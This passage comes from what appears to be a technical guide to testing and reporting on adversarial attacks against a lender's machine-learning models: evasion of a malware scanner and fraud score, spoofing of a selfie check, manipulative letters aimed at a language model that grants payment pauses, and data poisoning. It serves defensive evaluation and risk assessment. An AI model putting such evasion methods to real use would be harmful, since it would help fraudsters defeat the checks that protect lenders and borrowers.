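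AI agents can now carry out some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues argued nobody could automate. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest group of agents broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Those agents ran on models that are now well out of date, so a vendor should be expected to try an agent, provided that the test environment is isolated.

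### Checks a reader can apply

Some signs of a weak attack are visible in its results. Most of the checks below come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and from Athalye and colleagues.

| What the results should show | What a violation usually means |
|---|---|
| A larger budget for changes never lowers the success rate | The search is faulty, or the software returns its last attempt instead of its best |
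| With no limit on changes, the attack turns nearly every case | The tester is applying the attack wrongly, or the changes never reach the model |
| Full access works at least as well as outside access | The gradients are misleading |
| Random changes find almost nothing that the main attack missed | The main search is getting stuck |
| Doubling the search effort adds almost nothing | The tester stopped too early |
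| The attack beats a deliberately weakened model | The attack can't find even a weakness known to exist |

Suppose the vendor of model A, the attachment scanner, sends the lender these attack success rates for 500 malicious files that A normally blocks:

| Attack | Up to 10 KB added | Up to 50 KB added | Up to 200 KB added | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with full access | 6% | 9% | 7% | 34% |
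| Score-based, from outside | 11% | 22% | 31% | Not run |

The vendor's summary gives A's exposure as 9%, but three results point to misleading gradients. The gradient attack did worse with 200 KB than with 50 KB, although every change that fits in 50 KB also fits in 200 KB. With no limit, its success rate should have been close to 100%, because it could have replaced the whole file with a harmless one that A delivers. No attacker would want that, but it is a fair test of the software. The outside attack also did better than the one with full access.

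The exposure at 50 KB is therefore at least 22%, or 110 of 500 files. It is higher if the gradient attack turned any files that the other attack did not, because an attacker can use whichever works. If 20 of the 45 files that the gradient attack turned are not among the 110, the combined rate is 26%, or 130 files. Readers can't work out this combined rate from a report that gives only a separate rate for each attack.

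The doubling check is the easiest to run. A tester can also look at how many queries the successful searches took. In Birur and colleagues' tests, the typical successful search ended long before the cap of 256 queries, so a higher cap would probably have added few successes.

For the last check in the table, Zimmermann and colleagues devised a general method. They keep all of a neural network except its final layer, which they replace with one trained to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered to the permitted limit. The new model always has an evasive input within that limit. They run the original attack on it, along with a random search of similar length to see how hard the task is. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences in those 11 evaluations, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

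The lender's tester can do something similar with a copy of C, the fraud score. The tester adds a tree that subtracts 60 points when an application names a particular employer and asks for less than €7,000. C's scores stop at 100, so meeting both conditions brings any score down to 40 or less, and all 180 flagged frauds can now get below 60 through changes that the rules permit. If the search succeeds for only 30 of them, a low success rate on the real C doesn't show that C is robust. If random changes succeed just as often as the search, the planted weakness was too easy to find and the tester should choose a rarer combination.

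Passing every check doesn't prove that an attack is strong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check the paper lists.

### Averages that hide the easiest targets

A sound attack can still produce a misleading average. In the evasion test, free changes got 36 of the 180 flagged frauds past C, or 20%. Suppose 144 of the 180 used identities with long credit histories and seven of those (5%) got through, while the other 36 used identities with short histories and 29 (81%) got through. A fraud group that noticed the difference would buy only identities with short histories.

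Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for such weak spots. They chose 1% of a set of training photographs, mostly ones near the model's decision boundary, and gave each the most plausible wrong label. They then trained the model with a standard defence and searched for small changes that would restore the right label. The search succeeded on 91.10% of the photographs whose wrong label the model had learned, while an ordinary attack with the same limit succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary photographs.

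The gap probably overstates the danger, because pushing a mislabelled photograph towards what it shows should be easier than pushing a correctly labelled one away from what it shows. The gap is still a good reason to ask for results by group as well as the average.

### Data that flatters the model

The choice of test cases can mislead as much as the choice of attack. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten common faults in security research and finds them even in papers at top conferences. Three of these faults are especially likely to inflate a detection rate.

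A test can make a model look better than it is if the model was trained on data from after the test period. If a developer shuffles a year of malware and tests on a random tenth, the model will have trained on December's malware families before being tested on a file from March. For C, this applies to labels too. To test C as it would have been in March, it must be trained on the labels the lender had then, including January frauds still marked honest. Training on July's corrected labels would make C look better than it could have been.

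A test can also be weak because it contains near-duplicates of the training data, which let a model score well by remembering. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined ten collections of malware that researchers convert into pictures. In one, 50.6% of the test pictures had an identical or nearly identical picture in the training data. Removing files with the same fingerprint doesn't prevent this, because two files can differ in a version number and still produce the same picture. When Larson and Leach separated the copies and retrained on seven of the collections, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of them.

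The effect was larger in a collection of code samples used to train detectors of leaked passwords and keys. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) used 23,352 samples, of which 13,779 were exact copies with only 653 distinct texts among them. A model built from decision trees found 86% of the secrets when copies of the same sample appeared in both the training and test data, and 56% when the test contained only unique samples. Unique samples may also be harder for other reasons, but a large neural network lost much less, falling from 98% to 92%. The copies therefore distorted the comparison between models as well as each model's results.

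C can have this fault because one application can produce several records. All versions of an application should be on the same side of the split, as should all applications from the same fraud group.

The third fault is an unrealistic share of malicious cases. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of bias in malware experiments, shows that too much malware in the test set inflates precision, the share of blocked files that really are malicious. Take a scanner that blocks 95% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones:

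half the files malicious: 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 99%

one in a hundred malicious: 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 49%

The scanner is the same, but in the second case about half of the files it blocks are harmless. A buyer who knows the detection rate, the false-block rate and the share of malicious files in their own traffic can calculate this without a new test.

### How much a small number of successes can show

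A success rate from a sample needs a range around it. For a measured rate p from n independent attempts, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The paper masks that got past model B, the selfie check, in 15 of 150 attempts give 6.2% to 15.8%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rates near zero. With no successes it gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved the system perfect.

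The interval also shows how strict a pass mark is. The lender wants fewer than 5% of flagged frauds to get past C. If it changes C and five of 180 flagged frauds get through, the rate is 2.8%, but the interval runs from 1.2% to 6.3%, so the test hasn't shown that C meets the limit. For the top of the interval to stay below 5%, no more than three of the 180 can get through.

An attack success rate measured on only a few files can be almost meaningless. *More Is Never Less* (2026), which tests malware detectors month by month, treats one summary of monthly success rates as too unstable because some detectors caught only a handful of files in a month. If a detector catches four files and the attacker gets one of them past it, the success rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 70%.

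For a test with no successes, there is a shortcut. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. None of the 150 printed photographs got past B, so the upper 95% bound is 3/150, or 2%. (The Wilson interval gives 2.5%, because it leaves only 2.5% of the error on that side.)

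### Why 150 variants are not 150 attempts

The rule of three assumes that each attempt is independent. If the tester holds up one printed photograph 150 times, the results mostly describe that print. At worst they amount to one independent attempt, and after one failed attempt the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 95%.

Most tests fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent attempts as

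n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attempts with each fake and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how similar their results are. Ten prints used 15 times each, with ρ at 0.5, are worth 150/8, or about 19 independent attempts. The upper bound is then about 15% instead of 2%.

When every attempt fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results. The tester has to take it from another test in which some attempts succeeded, such as the one with paper masks, or assume the worst case and count only the ten prints. The same applies to 150 rewordings of one letter to D, or 150 files altered by one program.

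Even independent attempts cover only the kinds of attack the tester drew from, so a confidence interval based on them doesn't account for methods nobody tried. Using several different attackers helps somewhat. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which language models attack other language models, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

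### An attacker who can try again

A rate of 2% per attempt sounds low, and for someone with a single try it is. The calculation used for B's three tries gives someone with 100 independent tries a much better chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ = 87%

Even if all 150 attempts in a test fail, the system may still be one that an attacker with 100 tries would probably beat. To show that this attacker has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester would need about 5,800 independent attempts without a success, because the true success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.05%.

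As with the masks, the formula is too pessimistic if a fake that failed once tends to fail again. It is too optimistic if the attacker learns from each refusal. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time on the first try and 8.3 to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Fifteen independent tries at 1% would succeed at least once 14% of the time, so attackers at the top of that range probably learned something from earlier answers. Instead of relying on the formula, a tester can run whole campaigns, each with as many attempts as the attacker profile allows, and report the share that succeed.

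A model with random output needs to be tested several times on each input. Suppose the tester sends 50 manipulative letters to D, once each, and ten of them win a pause. This 20% success rate could mean that ten letters always work and 40 never do, or that every letter works one time in five. If borrowers can send the same letter ten times, the share of letters that succeed at least once stays at 20% in the first case but rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, in the second. The tester can distinguish the two cases by sending each letter ten times. The confidence interval should still be based on 50 letters, not 500 results.

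If a defence deliberately adds randomness, the tester should first switch it off or fix it at one value. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises this because an attack that fails even then is probably broken. Once the attack works, the tester turns the randomness back on and looks for input changes that succeed across many random draws.

### What a proof of robustness covers

A certificate of robustness doesn't depend on the quality of the attacks used in testing, because it proves that no change of a stated kind to a particular input will alter the model's decision. If an attack within those limits succeeds, the proof or the software behind it is wrong.

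Randomised smoothing produces such certificates by voting. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the model gives that answer for a share p of noisy copies, where p is more than half, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. With σ at 0.25, the value that Jung and Szyller used, and p at 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

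The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. For a small colour photograph stored as 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1, the certificate covers changing one number by 0.58 or all of them by about 0.01. The certificate applies to the vote, not the original model, so the owner has to run the model many times for each decision. It also has a small, stated chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from a sample.

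Formal verification uses calculation instead of sampling. Interval bound propagation, one of the faster methods, tracks the lowest and highest possible values through a network. If one step computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the final score stays above the blocking threshold across its whole range, no permitted change can evade the model. If the range crosses the threshold, there may still be no attack, because the method ignores links between values, which makes its ranges too wide. For the step a − a, it would give −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero.

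Both methods certify one input at a time, so certificates for the lender's 180 test frauds don't cover the next application. The certified poisoning bounds are similarly limited to one decision at a time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scale, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle several kinds of input.

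The main difficulty for security models is that attackers seldom make small changes. If a model stores employers the way it stores card types, naming a different employer turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, which is a change of size √2, or about 1.41. That is more than twice the 0.58 above, yet it takes a fraudster no effort. An attacker who adds 50 KB to a file makes a much larger change.

Some guarantees do match what attackers can do. A monotone malware detector's score never falls when its inputs rise. If the inputs record only what a file contains, such as which functions it calls, adding harmless content can't make malware look safer. The added text that fooled Cylance's product would not have worked on such a model. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that monotone models can give guarantees for changes to real files, and that any robust detector amounts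 to a monotone model on some suitable set of features. Monotonicity survives retraining because it comes from the model's form.

The defense prevents the detector from treating anything in a file as reassuring, even a valid signature from a known company. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who removes or rewrites suspicious code, unless the features are chosen so that those changes can't lower their values either.

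Model C may be the easiest of the lender's models to certify, because it is built from decision trees and takes form fields as input. An exact tree search can use the tester's rules about which fields an applicant can change and how hard each change is. Its proof therefore covers changes an applicant could actually make, as long as the list of fixed fields is right.

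## Reporting findings, choosing fixes and testing again

The lender's tester now has results for all four models. To decide what to repair, the head of lending needs to know who could carry out each attack, how often it works and what it would cost.

### What goes into a finding

Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn testers against writing that "the model was fooled", because it leaves out the attacker and the harm. They propose a nine-part record. The table shows this record for the evasion test on model C, the fraud score.

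| Part of the record | Entry for C |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outside applicant with a stolen identity, five attempts and up to €50 for changes |
| Operational objective | Fewer than 5% of flagged frauds get a score below 60 after changes |
| Influence surface | Stated income, employer, loan amount and device |
| Scenario | Agreed combinations of changes, tried in a fixed order |
| Induced behaviour | C scores the altered application below 60 and passes it to the credit check |
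| Objective violation | 90 of 180 flagged frauds passed, or 50% |
| Reproducibility | Fingerprint of C's file, thresholds, date of the credit bureau data, results for random changes |
| Operational impact | Up to €180,000 a month in extra losses |
| Remediation | Check employers against a source that applicants can't edit, then test again |

For a model whose answers vary, such as D, the payment-relief model, the tester should also record the number of trials and the success rate. If a person makes the final decision, the tester should record what that person saw.

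Each finding then gets one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Example from the lender | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Free changes get 36 of 180 flagged frauds past C | The owner has to reduce the risk or formally accept it |
| Conditional penetration | Altered frauds pass C only when the credit bureau's data is missing | A change of settings or permissions |
| Behavioural susceptibility | A flattering letter lowers D's probability for "refuse" from 0.97 to 0.92, but D still refuses | Monitoring, or more tests |
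| Non-security model failure | B, the selfie check, rejects a genuine customer in a dark room | Ordinary quality work |
| No observed penetration | None of 150 printed photographs gets past B | Nothing, but the result covers only that attack |

If an attacker can create the condition that a "conditional" finding depends on, the tester should say so, because the label can make the finding sound minor. For example, an attacker might send model A, the attachment scanner, a file that takes too long to scan.

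### Rating how serious it is

Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider severity scoring an unsolved problem. They would weigh factors such as how reliably the attack works, how much authority the model has, and whether anyone can reverse the model's action. A frequent failure may matter little if a later control always catches it, but even a rare failure may be unacceptable in a model that acts without further checks.

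Microsoft's engineers triage security flaws with a "bug bar", a table that assigns a severity to each type of flaw. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement that lists threats to machine learning. Microsoft (2023) announced a severity table for AI systems to give its engineers and outside researchers a common framework.

Microsoft rates evasion as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. If the attacker can only manipulate the model's output, Microsoft calls the flaw a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. Microsoft rates poisoning as Critical if the model's decisions affect other users, and Low if they affect only the attacker. It also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

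This table suits the lender badly. A fraudster who gets a loan by editing the employer field steals no data through C and arguably performs no privileged action, so the evasion finding might get no security rating. A finding that a loan officer can poison C with 250 records would get a Critical rating, even though the lender could lose the same loans either way. Microsoft wrote the table for its own products, where a poisoned model may affect many customers at once and a wrong answer often harms only the person who asked for it.

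Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches the flaw and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. In 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, published an advisory on forced misclassification in neural networks. CERT/CC left every field of the CVSS base score blank, which the page displays as a score of 0. This 0 should not be read as "harmless", because the impact, as the advisory explains, varies widely with the model's purpose and the system around it.

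CVSS also has no field for a success rate, only a coarse rating of attack complexity. C would probably get the same score whether 20% or 50% of altered frauds passed, although the expected profit per stolen identity is nearly three times as high at 50%. The newer *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, version 0.8, dated 19 March 2026, adds factors such as how independently an AI agent acts and which tools it can use. Those factors are more useful for agents than for a model that only returns a score.

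Red Hat, a software company, rates flaws in the AI models it supplies as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical, and doesn't change a rating when someone later releases a working attack. A fixed rating makes products easier to compare, but it would mislead the lender because its losses could grow quickly once a wording that fools D spread online. The lender should report the success rate, the monthly loss and the number of people affected, and add a label only if its IT department needs one.

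### Reporting a weakness to a vendor

Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately, give the vendor time to write a patch, and then publish. The flaw often gets a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write in *Securing AI* that these practices often shorten the time between discovery and repair, but that machine-learning flaws are often fundamentally different from other software flaws.

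*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security, legal and government experts, explains some of the ways flaws in models differ from flaws in ordinary software. Fixing a model may require retraining it, which costs money and can make it perform worse on legitimate cases. A weakness may disappear the next time the model is retrained, or exist only in one customer's version. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may or may not be attacking it. Owners are therefore more likely to limit the harm than to remove the weakness, and may knowingly keep a vulnerable model running. The participants still thought that existing processes could handle many of these flaws and saw no need for separate ones.

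Another dispute is over where the flaw lies. Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explored what would happen if flaws in both learning algorithms and finished models received CVE numbers. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, says that any number should go to the application around the model. It compares the model to a database that works as designed while a careless website lets strangers query it. The Proofpoint case fits this view, because the email filter revealed its scores in message headers. The view fits less well when customers can't repair the weakness by changing their own application. It also conveniently places responsibility on someone other than the model's supplier. GCVE's *CWE-1039* provides a general category for the weakness, defined as inadequate detection or handling of altered inputs in automated recognition.

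Suppose nine of the 12 letters that got an automatic pause from D falsely report an earlier decision. The lender sets D's threshold and edits D's list of answers, so the tester first repeats the attack with the vendor's own example settings. If the attack still works, the vendor can't reasonably blame the lender's configuration.

The report to the vendor should give the model version, the interface, the date, the answer list, the threshold, the 240 requests that D correctly refused at first and the limit of ten attempts. It should also give the results for irrelevant text of the same length. The tester sends five of the nine letters through a private channel and keeps the other four. If the vendor's new version stops the five but not the four, the vendor has probably only taught D to recognise the five it was sent.

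The two sides should agree on who else to tell and when. Other customers may need a warning before a fix exists, but publishing a working letter too early would mostly help people who want an undeserved pause. Musser and colleagues report wide support for telling people when a model judges them in a high-risk setting, although many participants opposed publishing every weakness.

### Whether the model has to be robust

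Before paying to repair a model, an owner should consider whether a change outside the model would be enough. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that it would be enough for most companies. They base this on the cost of robust models, the rarity of attacks and the availability of cheaper safeguards.

Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on honest cases. To weigh that against the benefit, let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of cases that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through robust training. In Raff and colleagues' equation, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other cases. If all errors cost the same, the two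 models break even when

z = A × p

If the original model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, a robust model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation gives

z = kAp / (1 − p + kp)

and with k at 10, the owner could give up 8.7 points instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster has moved a loan to a country that won't help recover it.

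They then assess how likely each kind of attack is against an average company, using their own judgement rather than measured rates. They consider attacks with full knowledge of the model impractical, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do damage. They consider poisoning unrealistic for outsiders, and evasion with little or partial knowledge realistic.

Recommended safeguards against evasion include charging for access, adding rules written by people, retraining often so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of decisions. The recommended safeguard against poisoning is a cryptographic signature covering each training example and its label.

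They apply this to eight published cases. For the Chinese tax platform, where criminals animated stolen photographs, they suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. For a speaker-recognition system, they suggest accepting calls only from registered phones. A printed patch on a hat can hide a face from recognition software, but it may also draw a guard's attention. The attack on Proofpoint's model left other parts of its email filter working. The main exception is Cylance's antivirus. They see few alternatives to a more robust model there, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home.

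Attackers can target the outer safeguard too, as researchers did with Cylance's list of exceptions. A signature proves that nobody has changed a label since someone signed it, but a dishonest fraud investigator can sign a false label. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend using several labellers.

The researchers' low estimate for poisoning is also open to doubt. They left out attacks that didn't use machine learning, such as users' poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and then found no example of poisoning by outsiders with little knowledge of the model. The campaigns against Gmail's spam filter that NIST describes suggest that the risk is real for services that learn from what strangers submit.

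An outer safeguard helps most when beating the model doesn't help the attacker beat the safeguard. Suppose half of the altered frauds get past C, and a telephone call to the employer catches half of all frauds when tested separately. If the two checks fail independently, 25% get through both. But if the fraudsters who get past C have invented an employer and answer its telephone themselves, the call catches almost none of them and the rate stays near 50%. The tester can measure the combined rate by sending the same attacks through both checks, instead of testing each separately and multiplying the rates.

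Raff and colleagues say that banks and other financial institutions, governments, and companies that supply models to others should worry about robustness, so the lender would not be exempt in any case. They also expect the risk to grow for other organizations, because the model will eventually be the easiest target as conventional security improves.

### Comparing the fixes

Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort controls into four layers: the computers and files, the material that can influence the model, the model's behaviour, and the outcome the owner wants to protect. A finding often needs a fix in more than one layer. The table compares eight common fixes.

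| Fix | How it works | Evidence | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | The model learns from attacked examples | CERT/CC called it the only well-tested defence in 2020 | Computation, and errors on honest cases | The attacker uses a kind of change that the training left out |
| Ensemble | Several different models decide together | Attack success fell from 100% to 32% on artificial data | More models to run and maintain | The models share a blind spot |
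| Less score detail | The attacker can't see which changes help | Visible scores let researchers copy Proofpoint's filter | Honest applicants learn less about a refusal | The attacker searches with decisions alone, or infers the score from a delay |
| Query limits | The attacker runs out of attempts | Successful searches against seven fixed-answer models took a median of 17 to 72 queries | Honest people who make mistakes get locked out | The attacker buys more identities or practises on a surrogate |
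| Inputs the attacker can't write | The model relies on records from elsewhere | Valid evasions of a payments model fell from 93.7 to 4.3 when the attacker could edit only customers' fields | Fees, and trouble for people with few records | A stolen identity brings a clean record with it |
| Trust filter on training data | Suspicious examples never reach the model | A filter stopped all ten attacks on a poisoned firewall rule | The same filter made the rule block 12 of 15 legitimate usernames | A trusted person supplies a false label |
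| Second independent check | The attacker has to beat two systems | Strong only if someone has tested both together | Delay and fees | Both checks read the same false information |
| Human review | A person can notice what the model missed | Varies with the reviewer, so the owner has to measure it | Staff time and delay | The reviewer has too many cases or sees only the model's summary |

CERT/CC recommends combining robust training with conventional layers of defence, and warns that robust training doesn't guarantee protection. In the Windows malware experiment described earlier, training a detector against one attack didn't reliably protect it from another, which supports the warning. The extra computation matters less for a small model. If C takes ten minutes to train, 100 times as much computation would take about 17 hours, so the lender should worry more about lost accuracy.

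In June 2026, Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues proposed an ensemble meant to hinder attackers who search for a model's boundary using only its decisions. Their program measures how important each input is and how stable the model's accuracy is when that input changes slightly. It trains ten models on different selections of inputs, with some noise added, and chooses about a third of them at random for each decision. An attacker who repeats a query may therefore get a different answer, which disrupts the search.

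On ordinary cases, the ensemble was 96.5% accurate, compared with 94.2% for the single model. The attack succeeded 32.49% of the time, down from 100%, and needed more queries in 78% of cases. Removing the random choice of models raised the attack's success rate by only about three points, to 35.63%, so most of the benefit did not come from the randomness. Removing the selection of inputs raised it to 51.45%.

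The data consisted of 600 artificial records with ten inputs each, and the researchers did not compare their design with other robust ones. They also used an existing search rather than one adapted to the defence. An adaptive attacker could send each case several times and take the most common answer. Someone committing fraud might not need to do this, because random decisions give applicants another chance to pass when they resubmit the same form. The lender would also have to explain to honest applicants why identical forms got different answers.

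A much simpler fix is to train C only on the version of each application that the lender used for its decision, which would remove the loan officer's 250 poisoned records from the training data. The loan officer could still leave a false employer in place until the decision, but the customer or a colleague might then notice it.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat human review as a control that needs its own test. Human review works better when reviewers have independent evidence, know where each piece came from, and have the time and authority to disagree with the model's output. An investigator who sees an application, a score of 62 and a list of reassuring facts chosen by software may simply confirm the software's result. The tester can measure this with altered applications, as with the letters that D referred to staff. The test should include a busy day, because an attacker can create one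 by submitting hundreds of applications.

### What a fix is worth for the fraud score

Suppose 12,000 applications reach C each month, of which 100 are fraudulent. A fraudulent application that gets past C costs the lender €4,000 on average, because the average loan is €8,000 and the selfie check stops half the impostors. The detection rates come from the evasion test.

| Situation | Frauds that C misses | Monthly loss |
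|---|---|---|
| No attack, 90% detection | 10 | 10 × €4,000 = €40,000 |
| Every fraudster makes changes costing up to €50, 45% detection | 55 | 55 × €4,000 = €220,000 |

The attack adds 45 misses and €180,000. The lender considers having investigators check 450 of the applications that C passes each month, chosen because C has rarely seen the employer before. At €10 each, the checks cost €4,500. If they catch 15 of the 45 extra frauds, they save

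15 × €4,000 = €60,000

which leaves €55,500 after the cost of the checks. The remaining 40 misses still cost €160,000, so the lender has reduced the problem without solving it.

This calculation leaves out the honest applicants. Nearly all of the other 435 people did nothing wrong, and some of them work for small firms that C has rarely seen. Suppose 30 of them are lost as customers because investigators wrongly refuse them or because they go elsewhere during the delay. If each would have earned the lender €600, the monthly benefit becomes

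€60,000 − €4,500 − (30 × €600) = €37,500

The checks would cost the lender more than they save if it lost more than 92 honest customers a month, about one in five of those checked. The €600 covers only the lender's loss. A person who is wrongly refused may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, so the head of lending should look at the number of people affected as well as the total in euros.

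The benefit also depends on how many fraudsters attack this way. The checks and the lost customers cost €22,500 a month even if nobody does. If the savings rise in proportion to the share of fraudsters who make such changes, the checks pay for themselves only when that share exceeds

€22,500 / €60,000 = 37.5%

The lender may not know what share of applications list invented employers. It could check 450 applications over one month, count those that do, and then decide whether to continue checking.

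A robust version of C that kept detection at 90% under attack would save the whole €180,000. Each honest customer lost costs €600, so losing 300 more a month, about 2.5% of the 11,900 honest applicants, would cancel that saving even before training costs. A robust model that wrongly refused another 4% of honest applicants would cost more than the attack. Checking employers against payroll records might be better than either option, but the tester would have to measure how much it helps.

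### When to test again

Retraining a model can make a tester's results outdated, just as it can an attacker's. Changes outside the model matter too, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues advise running attack scenarios before an updated model, data source or policy goes live.

| What changes | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The lender retrains C each month | Stored attacks every month, and a new search every quarter or when the stored results change |
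| Interface | D's vendor starts showing borrowers the probabilities | Attacks that use probabilities |
| Threshold or rule | The head of lending raises C's review threshold from 60 to 65 | False passes and false blocks at the new threshold |
| Data source | C starts reading employers from a payroll service | Who can write to the service, then evasion and poisoning |
| Known attacks | Someone releases a better face-swapping tool | That tool against B |
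| Another control | The laptops switch to the same scanner as the mail server | Both scans together |
| The attacker's costs | The cost of an attempt falls from €200 to €40 | The old result against the stricter limit, which drops from 5% to 1% |

A monthly test has to take little effort, so the tester should keep the altered applications that got past C and automatically score them with each new version of C. This quickly shows whether an old weakness has returned. It can't show that a fix works, because the lender may have repaired C with those same applications in mind.

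Suppose the lender changes C, and only eight of the 90 stored applications still pass. The tester then starts a new search from the original 180 frauds, imitating an attacker who knows about the change, and gets 60 of them through. The attack success rate is 33%, so C still fails its 5% limit.
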